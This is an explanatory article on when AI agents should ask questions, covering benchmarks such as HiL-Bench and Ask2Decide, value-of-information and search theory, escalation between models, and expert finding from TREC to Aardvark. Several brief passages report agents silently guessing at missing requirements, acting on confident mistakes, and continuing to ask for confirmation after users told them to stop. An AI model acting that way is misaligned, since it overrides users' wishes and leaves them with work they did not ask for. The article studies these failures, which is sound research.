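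All four models are now old. On 5 December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the Scale Labs ranking with 79.7 per cent, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3 and Grok 4.7 with 76.0. Scale Labs does not label these scores, but they appear to be the share of tasks passed in at least one of three attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3 per cent in this ranking but 24 in the original results, so the new scores aren't strictly comparable with the table above. Even compared with 38.3 per cent, the best models have doubled the pass rate in less than a year.

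They still fail about a fifth of the tasks. Scale Labs lists pass rates of about 99 per cent for the leading models on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a set of coding tasks with full specifications. The tasks are different and half of HiL-Bench is database work, so missed gaps may not account for the whole difference, but they probably account for much of it. A pass rate also doesn't show how many irrelevant questions a model asked.

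### Training a model to ask

If models fail to ask because nothing in their training rewarded it, a different reward should help. Trinh and colleagues tried this on Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model, using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. The model received:

- +0.3 for each question that targeted a gap;
- −0.1 for each question that was irrelevant or repeated one it had already settled;
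- at the end, the share of the task's gaps it had asked about.

For example, an agent that asks five questions about a task with four gaps, addresses three of the gaps and wastes two questions receives a reward of 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.75 = 1.45. The researchers did not reward Ask-F1 directly, because a single score at the end would barely indicate to the model which questions were good.

The researchers trained one version of the model on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, then tested both on 30 unseen tasks from each field. Precision, recall and pass rates all rose. Each version also asked better questions in the field it wasn't trained on, although these gains were smaller. They conclude that the model learned a general skill of detecting uncertainty it can't resolve on its own.

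The transfer is good evidence that the model learned more than a few facts about databases. But the two fields shared the same tool, the same kinds of gap and the same judge of which questions were relevant, and every task in both had at least three gaps. The model could have partly learned that such tasks always have something missing, and how to phrase questions the tool accepts. The reward also favours asking. In a task with four gaps, a question that hits a new one earns 0.3 plus another 0.25 at the end, while a miss loses 0.1, so asking raises the expected reward whenever the chance of a hit exceeds about 15 per cent. A busy colleague might want a higher chance than that before being asked.

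Agents can also ask better questions without training. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) had an agent estimate whether the answer would be worth the trouble of asking. The untrained agent satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of its users' preferences, compared with 44 per cent for an agent trained to ask, and it asked about a fifth as many questions.

### Missing facts that change the decision

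HiL-Bench treats every planted gap as essential, but in most work a person could tell the agent many things that wouldn't change what it does. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Ask2Decide, which tests whether agents ask for the information that would change what they do. It has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles, rostering nurses and scheduling train crews. The agent receives a short request and a set of records, and an "operator" knows facts about today that the records omit or get wrong. In one task, the records list vehicle 1 as due back at the depot by 11:40, but today it must return by 10:00.

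The operator answers only questions about specific things, so the agent learns nothing by asking "any other constraints?" The agent knows that its first plan will count and that it should ask before planning.

These tasks all have a mathematically best plan, so a computer can work out how much each hidden fact matters. The researchers first give every plan a loss: 1 if it can't be carried out, and otherwise the fraction by which it falls short of the best possible plan, up to a maximum of 1. An agent that hasn't asked about a fact h faces two possible problems, one in which h holds and one in which the records are right, and has to choose a single plan for both. The value of h is the loss that even the safest choice risks:

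Δ(h) = min over plans x of max{loss of x if h holds, loss of x if it does not}

If the same plan is best in both cases, Δ is zero and the agent had no need to ask. A fact can affect profit without changing which plan is best. In a task about blending sweets, the best possible profit today is $2,800, and it would be $3,250 if the price of glucose syrup had not changed. The best blend is the same at either price, so an agent loses nothing by not knowing about the change. The price of maltose does change the best blend. An agent that doesn't ask about it could fall 9.3 per cent short, even if it knows everything else and chooses cautiously.

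The value of a fact also depends on what the agent already knows. In a task about door-to-door rides, a 25-minute limit on each ride doesn't change the best plan on its own, but it does when combined with the other hidden facts. The researchers therefore calculate each fact's value twice, once with none of the other hidden facts known and once with all of them.

As a control, they added "twins", facts that sound just as important but have no effect on the best plan. For instance, vehicle 2 must also be back early today, but the best plan already brings it back in time. An agent that thinks about its plan should ask about vehicle 1 more often than about vehicle 2.

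| Model | Questions per task | First plan impossible | Loss of first plan | Loss when told everything | Relevant facts learned | Twins learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3% | 0% |

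All four models planned much better when they were told everything, so most of their losses came from what they hadn't found out. They also didn't choose their questions well. The three that asked regularly learned relevant facts only 5 to 11 percentage points more often than twins, and with 43 tasks the margins of error are wide enough that the true preference for relevant facts could be even smaller. On 17 larger tasks, this preference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and learned 37 per cent of the relevant facts and 39 per cent of the twins.

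GLM-5.3 Flash passes 56 per cent of tasks in the ranking by Scale Labs, which it could hardly do without asking questions, but it asked almost none in Ask2Decide. This may be because the gaps are easier to notice in HiL-Bench, where an agent runs into an undefined term or two conflicting rules. In Ask2Decide, the records give a return time for vehicle 1 that doesn't look wrong. To do well, an agent has to consider which of its records would change the plan if they were out of date, and check those.

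Losses fell to between 0.42 and 0.62 when the operator could reject a plan and the agent could revise it up to twice. Even GLM-5.3 Flash improved to 0.62, since an agent whose plan is rejected learns that something is missing without having to notice it on its own.

The operator in these results was a *simulated participant*, a language model playing a person. To make it realistic, Tang, Fan and colleagues first had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions. When replying to a wrong plan, people left out the fact that would have corrected it 43 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a language model with simple instructions. The researchers then adjusted the simulated operator to behave more like the people. Tests that skip this step may make it too easy for agents to recover after failing to ask a question.

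### How often do deployed agents ask?

One objection is that both tests plant gaps far more densely than real work does, and that an agent trained to do well on them would pester people. Neither test includes tasks in which the agent should ask nothing. Ask-F1 penalises irrelevant questions, but precision depends heavily on how common gaps are. An agent might spot 80 per cent of real gaps and wrongly suspect a gap in 5 per cent of the places where nothing is missing. If a task has four gaps in 20 places, 80 per cent of the agent's questions will be about real gaps, but that share falls to about 7 per cent in ordinary work with one gap in 200 places.

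Real requests do contain gaps that matter, though. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses 20,574 real sessions with coding agents and identifies 16,118 episodes in which the developer visibly objected to something the agent had done. In 27 per cent of these episodes, the agent had misread what the developer wanted. In 44 per cent of those misreadings, the request had left out something consequential, which the agent filled with a plausible guess. For example, one developer asked for pagination, meaning numbered pages, and got a page that scrolls endlessly. The sessions contained about 1,900 such guesses, or one for every eleven sessions, whereas HiL-Bench has nearly four gaps in every task. The true number must be higher, because the count omits wrong guesses that nobody objected to, but it would have to be many times higher to match HiL-Bench.

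In the same sessions, some agents made the opposite mistake and kept asking for confirmation even after developers had told them not to and had complained repeatedly.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of about 500,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, up to early 2026, found that the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, and takes the pattern as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but acknowledges that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. Many of the stops had little to do with missing knowledge. The most common reason, at 35 per cent, was to offer a choice between approaches. Another 13 per cent were to clarify a vague or incomplete request,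 and 12 per cent were to request missing passwords or access.

In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), researchers outside Anthropic, studied almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers had agreed to share, with data up to September 2026. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3 per cent of turns, which the researchers note is much lower than Anthropic's figure. Users interrupted it in 3.5 to 5.2 per cent of turns and pushed back after about 46 per cent of their prompts. The developers were early adopters working on public projects, who may give clearer instructions or work differently from Anthropic's customers.

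A rate of 3 per cent could be too low or about right. Users push back over many problems that a question would not have prevented, such as faulty code, and most turns may need no question. Calculating recall requires knowing how many gaps there were to notice, and nobody knows that number for real sessions.

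## Whom should an agent ask first, and when is asking worth the cost?

An agent that notices a gap in its knowledge must decide whether to ask about it. A question takes somebody's time, and the answer may not change what the agent does. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, offers a way to weigh that time against the likely benefit of an answer, and the agent can use the same reasoning to choose whom to ask first.

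### What an answer is worth

Suppose the agent drafting the renewal quote thinks the discount limit is 12 per cent with probability 0.6 and 15 per cent with probability 0.4. If it offers 12 and the limit is 15, the customer will haggle, which takes 50 minutes of the sales team's time. If it offers 15 and the limit is 12, someone has to spend 60 minutes withdrawing the offer and apologising. The expected loss is therefore 0.4 × 50 = 20 minutes for offering 12 and 0.6 × 60 = 36 minutes for offering 15, so without more information the agent should offer 12. If it knew the limit, it would lose no time, so knowing the limit is worth 20 minutes.

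This is the *value of information*: the expected utility of the best action after the answer, minus the expected utility of the best action now. If y stands for a possible answer, a for an action and U for utility, then

VoI = Σ P(y) · max over a of E[U(a) | y] − max over a of E[U(a)]

The value can't be negative, because the agent can ignore the answer. It is zero if every possible answer would lead to the same action. Ask2Decide, by Tang and colleagues, uses a measure that is also zero in that situation, but it takes the worst case over the possible answers instead of the average.

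The value of an answer depends on more than how unsure the agent is. If the haggling took only 10 minutes, the agent would be just as unsure of the limit, but knowing it would be worth 4 minutes instead of 20.

If a colleague knows the answer with probability p, and the agent learns nothing about the limit from "I don't know", then asking is worth p times the value of the answer. The agent should ask when that exceeds c, the time asking takes. Suppose the agent thinks Tomas, who heads finance, has a 0.6 chance of knowing, and asking him takes 6 minutes. An analyst has a 0.3 chance, and asking her or him takes 1 minute. If the answer is worth 20 minutes, asking Tomas is worth 12 minutes and asking the analyst is worth 6, so both are worth asking. If the answer is worth 4 minutes, those values fall to 2.4 and 1.2, so only the analyst is worth asking.

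### The order of asking

Tomas is twice as likely to know, so he may seem the natural person to start with. But if the agent asks the analyst first, it needs Tomas only in the 70 per cent of cases where the analyst doesn't know:

- analyst first: 1 + 0.7 × 6 = 5.2 minutes;
- Tomas first: 6 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4 minutes.

Either way, the agent gets an answer with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.72, so starting with the analyst is simply cheaper.

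The same comparison shows that an agent should ask people in descending order of p/c, the chance that a person knows the answer divided by the minutes it takes to ask them. Asking person 1 and then person 2 takes an expected c₁ + (1 − p₁)c₂ minutes, and the reverse order takes c₂ + (1 − p₂)c₁. Cancelling the common terms shows that starting with person 1 is faster when p₁c₂ > p₂c₁, or equivalently when p₁/c₁ > p₂/c₂. In a longer list, swapping two neighbours doesn't change the expected time spent on anyone before or after them, because the chance that neither of the two knows is the same in both orders. If a list isn't in descending order of p/c, swapping neighbours until it is will therefore reduce the expected time. The analyst offers a 0.3 chance per minute and Tomas 0.1, so the agent should ask the analyst first.

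### Referrals, shared ignorance and delay

The rule assumes that an agent learns nothing useful from a "no". But people who don't know often give a *referral*, naming someone else who may. Suppose the office manager never knows discount limits but can always name someone who was at the March meeting, and that person is certain to know. Asking the office manager takes 1 minute, and asking the person she names takes 3. Because she never knows the answer herself, her p/c is zero, so the rule would put her last.

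Geiger and Barnett, in *Optimal Satisficing Tree Searches*, treat this kind of problem as digging for treasure, where a poor layer of soil may be worth removing for what lies under it. Their method joins an inquiry to the one it opens up and gives the pair a single ratio. If r is the chance that the first person doesn't know but leads the agent to the second, the ratio is

(p₁ + r·p₂) / (c₁ + r·c₂)

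For the office manager and the person she names, the ratio is (0 + 1) / (1 + 3) = 0.25, so she comes after the analyst and before Tomas. The expected cost falls to 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.8 minutes, and the agent is now sure to get an answer. Geiger and Barnett prove that a fixed order is best when there is only one route to each person. If the agent can reach someone only through two others, the best next step can depend on what it has heard so far.

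Correlated chances are harder to handle, except when the agent is sure that exactly one colleague knows the limit. In that case, each "no" raises the remaining colleagues' chances in the same proportion, so the order by p/c stands. Kadane and Simon's *Optimal Detection Search* covers this case and the independent one with a single theorem. But people who attend the same meetings tend to know the same things. Suppose the analyst has an assistant who knows the limit exactly when the analyst does. The assistant may have the second-best ratio on the list, but is not worth asking once the analyst has said no, so the agent needs to revise its probabilities after every reply.

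Delay can reverse the best order of asking. Suppose Tomas replies within 2 hours and the analyst within 8, and an hour of waiting is as bad for the company as a minute of work. The expected total is then equivalent to 11.6 minutes of work if the agent starts with Tomas, 14.6 if it starts with the analyst, and 11.4 if it writes to both at once, because the hours saved outweigh the attention wasted. The timing of a question also matters. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites older experiments on people at work in which the effect of an interruption depended on when it came.

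### Pandora's boxes

Economists have studied a more general version of the problem. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) imagines Pandora facing several closed boxes. Each contains an unknown reward and has its own opening cost, delay and odds. She opens as many as she likes, one at a time, and keeps only the best reward she finds.

Weitzman's solution gives each box a *reservation price* z, the sure reward that would leave Pandora indifferent between taking it and opening the box. If opening a box takes no time, z is the number at which the expected gain from opening it, E[max(x − z, 0)], equals its cost c, where x is the reward inside. She should open the closed box with the highest z next, and stop once the best reward in hand exceeds the z of every closed box. This rule works even though each z depends only on its own box.

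If a box holds a reward R with probability p and otherwise nothing, then z = R − c/p. When R is the same for every box, the box with the highest p/c has the highest z, so under Weitzman's rule the agent asks people in descending order of p/c. The rule also determines whether to ask at all, because z is above zero only if pR exceeds c. If an answer is worth 20 minutes, z is 16.7 for the analyst and 10 for Tomas. If it is worth 4 minutes, z is 0.7 for the analyst and −6 for Tomas, so the agent should ask the analyst and give up if the analyst doesn't know.

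When rewards differ, the rule can favour first trying an option that will probably fail. In one of Weitzman's examples, a company can develop one or both of two technologies but will use only one. Alpha would save 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega would save 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing, and it costs more and takes longer to develop. Alpha looks better by every usual standard, yet the company should start with omega, because success would end the search and the company can still develop alpha if omega fails. An agent faces a similar choice when one colleague can offer a rough figure and another might have the signed approval.

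A seeker's problem differs from Pandora's in three ways. Pandora can see what is in a box once she opens it, but an agent can't always tell a correct answer from a confident mistake. Her boxes also don't refer her to other boxes, and the contents of one reveal nothing about the rest. Weitzman warns that the rule "does not readily generalize" and that the best strategy could be very complicated when rewards are correlated. He suspects that, other things being equal, a box that is informative about the others would be worth opening. That would favour asking the colleague who knows most about what everyone else is working on.

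### Estimating the value with a language model

To apply the theory, an agent needs a list of possibilities, their probabilities and the value of each outcome. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, January 2026) gets the probabilities from the language model itself. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want. For each candidate question, it predicts the possible replies and re-estimates the probabilities given each one. Ordinary arithmetic then gives the question's value. The agent asks the question with the highest value net of cost, and acts once no question is worth its cost.

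Dong and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, flight recommendations and online shopping. One guessing game mixed a low-stakes task (naming an animal, for 1 point) with a high-stakes one (diagnosing a disease, for 10 points). In the main rival method, the model asks questions until its confidence passes a threshold, which somebody has to tune for each task and cost. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores in the mixed game.

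| Cost per question | Best rival, after tuning | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 (never ask) | −0.96 |

Across all the tasks, the method matched or beat the best tuned rival in 18 of 20 conditions. Unlike a confidence threshold, it accounts for the stakes, and it asked for several more rounds when the task was a diagnosis. In the last row, however, it scored below an agent that never asks. An agent that valued questions correctly would not score lower, so the model presumably overestimated how useful its questions would be. The tests also involved a single user who always knew the answer, so they don't cover cases where the person asked doesn't know.

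Sometimes the agent can learn as much by acting as by asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* presents REVOIR, a method that also counts what the agent would learn if the user corrected its first attempt. When users could correct answers, REVOIR running on Llama 3.1 8B needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while every other method needed more. The renewal agent could likewise send Ruth a draft at 12 per cent and let her object, but it can't treat a quote to the customer as a draft. Without REVOIR, GPT-5.4-mini sought very few clarifications even at its higher reasoning-effort settings, and its answers improved little.

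### Handing over to a stronger model

A more capable AI system can also hold the knowledge an agent lacks. *Escalation* means passing a question or decision to a person or a stronger system. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (August 2026), Shaikh works out when a small, cheap model should escalate to a larger one partway through an answer.

Let b be the chance that the small model will be right if it finishes, and q the chance that the large one would be. A wrong answer costs L, handing over costs g, and finishing costs k. Handing over then has an expected cost of g + (1 − q)L, and finishing has an expected cost of k + (1 − b)L. The small model should hand over when

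b < q − (g − k)/L

In Shaikh's simulation, q is 0.9, g is 0.15 and L is 1. Once the small model has finished its answer, k is zero, and the model should hand over unless its answer is at least 75 per cent likely to be right.

Earlier in the answer, this formula hands questions over too soon, because it ignores what a little more text would show about the model's chances of success. Applied throughout, it handed over 62 per cent of questions after the first token (a word or part of a word) and got 93.4 per cent right. A rule that accounted for the value of waiting handed over only 40 per cent, got 96 per cent right and used less computation.

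Both rules depend on b, which the small model has to estimate from signs such as how evenly its probability is spread over possible next words. Shaikh proves that for a model using the formula, errors in b add at most L times their average size to the expected cost. The danger arises when the model is wrong but shows every sign of being right. When Shaikh made 30 per cent of the simulated failures look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2 to 85.7 per cent, and the model escalated less often even though it needed more help.

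Shaikh also tried a simpler version, with one fixed threshold, on 257 programming tasks. Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B solved 62.3 per cent of them alone, and 74.7 per cent when it could hand over to the 7B version. The pair generated slightly fewer tokens in total than the small model did alone, because it abandoned answers that were going badly. Comparing token counts makes the method look more efficient than it is, since the larger model is nearly five times the size and uses more compute per token. The 7B model also failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the smaller one had failed. A question that is hard for one model is often hard for the next, and the same is probably true of colleagues, but the formula treats q as fixed.

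### Many agents, one person

So far, c has been fixed. But when several agents depend on the same person, each question also delays the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, October 2026) models a manager who is available only some of the time and answers one question per period. Each agent lacks one fact. In each period, it can search old records for that fact or do work that doesn't depend on it, and it can send the manager a question at any point.

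Suppose there are two purchases, A and B. A is urgent, and its agent has a 75 per cent chance of finding the missing fact in the records. B is less urgent, and its agent has a 10 per cent chance. The manager should answer A first. Now add C, which is less urgent still but which only the manager can settle. The manager should then answer B first, since A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave the manager free for C. Nothing about A or B has changed, so a score calculated separately for each task, such as p/c, cannot always give the right order.

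Wang and colleagues propose valuing a manager's attention by how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. If neither task can proceed without the manager, the value is the loss per period from delaying the less urgent one, multiplied by the average wait for the manager. For example, the value is 2 if the manager is available half the time and the less urgent task loses 1 per period. In 864 simulated cases, losses under this policy were on average 0.07 per cent higher than under the best possible policy, and 18 to 31 per cent lower than under three simple rules, one of which was always to ask.

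Their model also shows why counting an agent's questions is a poor way to judge it. An agent with other work to do should often ask sooner, because it can keep working while it waits. Letting agents withdraw questions they have since answered for themselves can also make it better to ask sooner. When withdrawal was allowed in one single-agent example, the chance that the manager had to answer rose from 50 to 75 per cent, but the total cost fell slightly because the task finished sooner.

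In a case study, agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol handled purchases in groups of four. Each had to choose the cheapest supplier that could deliver in time, without knowing the deadline. A search returned six documents, which might include the real deadline along with outdated versions and deadlines for other purchases. When the manager was available a quarter of the time and searching was expensive, the policy cost 11.2 per cent less on average than one that ignored the other agents. Agents following the policy searched 3.6 times and asked 3 questions per group, while those that ignored the other agents asked 4 questions and never searched. There were only ten groups and the savings varied widely (a standard deviation of 27 percentage points), but the average was close to the 9.4 per cent the model had predicted. When searching was expensive but the manager was always available, the policy saved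 nothing compared with always asking.

The agents made no mistakes in reading the documents, but the policy determined when they asked, using probabilities that the researchers supplied.

### Where the probabilities come from

A working agent has to estimate figures like the 0.6 for Tomas. It can ask its language model, but models are often bad at this. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) tested separately how well a model estimates probabilities and how well it acts on them. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small model, a version of Pandora's problem in which one box holds a prize and the model can either check a box, for a penalty, or guess. When they told it the probabilities, it could follow the best strategy. When they asked how confident it was of answering factual questions correctly, its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 62 percentage points on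 average. Adjusting its stated confidence using past results cut the gap to 3 points.

That adjustment needs a set of questions with known answers. Such questions are plentiful for general knowledge, but a new agent has no record of how often Tomas knew a discount limit and would have to build one from experience. Dong and colleagues found the models reasonably well calibrated when guessing animals and less so when diagnosing diseases. Calibration is probably harder still for a company's private arrangements.

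Rough estimates may be enough for choosing the order. The analyst should come before Tomas as long as the analyst's chance of knowing is above 0.1, so the estimate of 0.3 could be almost three times too high without changing the order. If the agent overestimates everybody by the same factor, the order also stays the same. The decision whether to ask is more sensitive to errors. When the answer is worth 4 minutes, the analyst is worth asking only if the chance is above 0.25. Small errors near that threshold do little harm, because asking and not asking are almost equally good there. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they gave their policy wrong probabilities. Its average cost rose to at most 0.74 per cent above the best possible, but in the worst single case it was 10 per cent above.

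Errors about the fact itself can be more serious than errors about who knows it. An agent that is certain the limit is 15 per cent, because it read that figure in last year's quote, will calculate that the answer has no value and ask nobody, however little effort asking takes. The GPT models that acted on confident mistakes in HiL-Bench would have gained little from this calculation unless something had first made them doubt their beliefs.

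## How can a knowledgeable person be found from written records?

An agent that has just joined a company has never seen Tomas answer a question, but it may have access to what he and his colleagues have written. *Expert finding* is the task of ranking people by how likely they are to know about a topic, based on documents, messages, code changes or the questions they have answered. A newcomer can use such a ranking in place of long-serving colleagues' memory of who knows what.

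### Staff profiles

The simplest method is to ask employees what they know. Balog, Azzopardi and de Rijke (2008), in *A language modeling framework for expert finding*, describe early "yellow pages" systems in which employees rated their own skills against a fixed list of keywords. Creating and updating a profile took so much work that employees rarely did it, and the profiles soon stopped matching what they had learned on the job.

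Later systems worked from text that people produce anyway. Some used only one kind of record, such as e-mail, or software and its documentation. P@noptic (2001) drew on documents from the whole organisation. It joined all the text associated with each person into one long document, then searched these documents as a search engine searches web pages.

### Two ways to score a person

In 2006, the same three researchers formalised this approach and its main rival in *Formal models for expert finding in enterprise corpora*. Both start from Bayes' theorem. If e is a person and q is a query, such as "discount limit", then

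P(e | q) = P(q | e) · P(e) / P(q)

P(q) is the same for everyone, and so is P(e) if there is no prior reason to favour anybody. That leaves P(q | e), the probability that text representing what the person knows would produce the words of the query. To estimate it, let P(t | d) be term t's share of the words in document d, and let P(d | e) be the weight of document d among those linked to person e.

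The *profile model* blends all of a person's documents into one set of word frequencies, then checks the query against the blend:

P(q | e) = Π over terms t of [ Σ over documents d of P(t | d) · P(d | e) ]

The *document model* checks the query against each document separately, then credits the people linked to the documents that match:

P(q | e) = Σ over documents d of [ Π over terms t of P(t | d) ] · P(d | e)

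The full versions also mix in a little of each word's frequency in the whole collection, so that one missing word doesn't reduce a score to zero.

Suppose the renewal agent finds three documents that contain "discount" or "limit":

| Document | "discount" | "limit" | Linked to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note on discounts for early payment | 10% | 0% | Account manager |
| Note on customers' credit limits | 0% | 10% | Account manager |
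| E-mail proposing a meeting on discount limits | 4% | 4% | Ruth |

The account manager's two documents each have a weight of one half, so each word makes up 5 per cent of the blended profile. In the profile model, the account manager scores 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 and Ruth scores 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016, so the account manager ranks first. In the document model, each of the account manager's documents scores zero because it lacks one of the words, while Ruth still scores 0.0016 and ranks first.

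The document model gets this case right because the account manager has never written about discount limits. The profile model works better when the evidence of someone's knowledge is scattered across documents. For example, a scientist who has written one paper on selenium and another on soils may be the right person to ask about selenium in soil.

These scores only rank people. Ruth's 0.0016 estimates the probability of two words, not the probability that she knows the limit, so the agent can't use it to decide whether asking her is worthwhile. It would first have to learn how often people with similar scores knew the answer.

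### What counted as an expert at TREC

The US standards institute NIST runs the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which gives research groups the same documents and queries so that they can compare search methods. From 2005 to 2008, TREC's Enterprise track included a task of finding experts. In *Overview of the TREC-2005 Enterprise Track*, Craswell, de Vries and Soboroff found it hard to imagine that any organisation would release its intranet, even for research. They chose the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a standards body that conducts most of its business in public, and gave participants 331,037 of its web pages and a list of 1,092 people to rank.

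The organisers changed how they decided who was an expert almost every year:

- *2005*: The queries were the names of 50 W3C working groups, and every member of a group counted as an expert on its subject.
- *2006*: The research groups taking part wrote the topics and judged the candidates themselves, according to Soboroff, de Vries and Craswell (2008), in *Overview of the TREC 2006 Enterprise Track*. They were generous. NIST's *Enterprise Track results, expert search task* lists 1,393 experts with supporting documents for 49 topics, or about 28 each.
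- *2007*: The documents came from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and its science communicators developed the topics and judged the results.
- *2008*: The topics came from real e-mails to CSIRO's enquiries desk, but CSIRO had nobody available to judge, so the participants did it again.

The usual measure is mean average precision, which is 1 if every expert ranks above everyone else and falls as experts rank lower. The table compares the models in the first three years, including a *proximity* version of the profile model, which counts only words near the person's name.

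| Model | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile, automatic settings | 0.19 | 0.32 | |
| Document, automatic settings | 0.21 | 0.47 | |
| Proximity profile, best settings | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Document, best settings | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

The document model beat the plain profile model, although the difference in 2005 could have been due to chance. The proximity version beat the document model in two of the three years. Balog and colleagues recommend the document model to anyone who already has a search engine, since the only addition it needs is a list of who is linked to each document. They recommend the proximity version where accuracy matters more than speed. In 2008, the University of Amsterdam scored 0.39 with the proximity version, 0.37 with the document model and 0.43 with the two combined. Adding evidence from the wider web raised the combined score to 0.45, the best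 result of the year.

Both models did much better in 2006 than in 2005 on the same documents. With automatic settings, the document model's average precision more than doubled. Its mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the position of the first expert on the list) rose from 0.61 to 0.94, so the top name in 2006 was nearly always an expert. Balog and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how experts were identified. The 2005 membership lists came from outside the collection, but the 2006 judges looked at documents to decide who was an expert, and such judges tend to pick the same people as a program reading those documents. The 2006 scores may therefore be too high, but the 2005 scores may also be too low, because membership of a working group is a crude sign of knowledge.

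The 2008 results also depended on who judged expertise. Balog, Thomas and colleagues report in *Overview of the TREC 2008 Enterprise Track* that majority agreement among participants yielded 10.4 experts per topic, unanimous agreement yielded 4.8, and a professional searcher working by hand found 2.4. Scoring against the searcher's list lowered the best system's average precision from 0.45 to 0.30 and its mean reciprocal rank from 0.87 to 0.50. Some of that drop is inevitable because it is harder to find experts when there are fewer of them, but a seeker that needs one of two people faces the same difficulty.

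### Aardvark

Nobody tested the candidates in any of those four years by asking them a question. Aardvark, a question-answering service that opened to the public in 2009, put questions to candidates thousands of times a day. It used *routing*, which means predicting who would answer best and sending the question to that person, whereas on most question-and-answer sites people post a question and wait for someone to notice it. Aardvark's users asked by instant message, e-mail or text, and it looked for answerers mainly among their friends, friends of friends, and people from the same schools and companies.

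Horowitz and Kamvar (2010), in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Social Search Engine*, give a simplified version of its scoring rule. For a question q from user j, the score of a possible answerer i is

s(i, j, q) = P(i | j) · Σ over topics t of P(i | t) · P(t | q)

P(t | q) is the extent to which the question is about topic t, and P(i | t) measures how strongly that topic is associated with person i. P(i | j) is the chance that i will satisfy the asker, j, regardless of the question. It depends on whether they have friends in common, similar interests, and messages of similar length and politeness.

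Suppose a question is 70 per cent about tennis and 30 per cent about Manhattan. Ann scores 0.02 on tennis and 0.01 on Manhattan, which gives her 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.017. Ben's scores are the reverse, which gives him 0.013. If Ben's connection to the asker is twice as strong as Ann's, he ranks first even though she knows more about tennis.

Aardvark compiled a list of topics for each user. Users named at least three themselves, their friends could suggest more, and the software extracted others from online profiles and status updates. Aardvark then corrected the list using feedback, which a staff profile lacks. It sent users fewer questions on a topic if they had declined such questions or if an asker had disliked their answer.

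In the month to 20 October 2009, 87.7 per cent of questions received at least one answer. The median wait was 6 minutes 37 seconds, and 57.2 per cent of questions had an answer within 10 minutes. Askers who rated their answers called 70.4 per cent of them good and 15.5 per cent bad. They rated 76 per cent of answers from within their social network good, compared with 68 per cent of those from outside it.

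An agent looking for a discount limit shouldn't expect to do as well. Nearly two-thirds of a sample of 1,000 Aardvark questions were at least partly a matter of opinion, such as where to find a great deli in Baltimore. Thousands of people can answer a question like that, whereas only two know the discount limit. Aardvark also had 90,361 users to choose from. When 200 askers tried the same questions on Google, they got satisfactory answers about as often (70.5 per cent of the time, against 71.5 on Aardvark), though they rated Aardvark's answers higher. The comparison probably favours Aardvark, because the askers had chosen to send it those questions, sometimes after a search had failed.

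### What language models add

Expert-finding systems of the TREC era worked best with very short queries. Each 2008 topic came with the original e-mail and a summary of two or three words. One e-mail asked for the people behind trials of selenium as a soil additive to improve the health of sheep, and its summary was "selenium soil". Two groups tried expert search with and without the full e-mail, and both did better without it.

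A language model can read the whole message and work out what kind of knowledge it requires. *LLM-Powered Knowledge Graphs for Enterprise Intelligence and Analytics* (2025) describes a system in which a user uploads an entire discussion thread, and the model extracts and ranks the skills and concepts involved. The software then follows links from these to people in a graph of the company's data, and the model reorders the candidates. This should also help when people use different words for the same thing. For example, a word-frequency search for "discount limit" would miss an e-mail in which Ruth calls it a "rebate ceiling".

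Tests of AI search over company data now routinely include finding people. *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* (2025) builds its questions from 41 templates, and 14 of them, the largest group, are about people. For one of these, the system must identify which team members shared demonstrations of competitors' products. Records can establish who did that, but they can only suggest who understands the products. A good score on such questions would therefore show that a system can trace people's actions through scattered files, which is useful for finding experts but not enough by itself.

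### From writing about a topic to knowing it

All of these methods treat writing about a topic as a sign of knowing about it. Balog and colleagues acknowledge that their models include nothing specific about what it means to be an expert. The models take a person's name appearing near a topic's words as evidence that the person knows the topic, and would work the same way for places or events.

People can write a lot about something because they don't know it. A new salesman who asks five colleagues what the discount limit is will write more about discount limits than Ruth ever has. An agent can't tell his questions from her answers by counting words, but a language model that reads the messages usually can. Text that an AI system drafted is also weak evidence of the sender's knowledge, since the sender may have barely read it.

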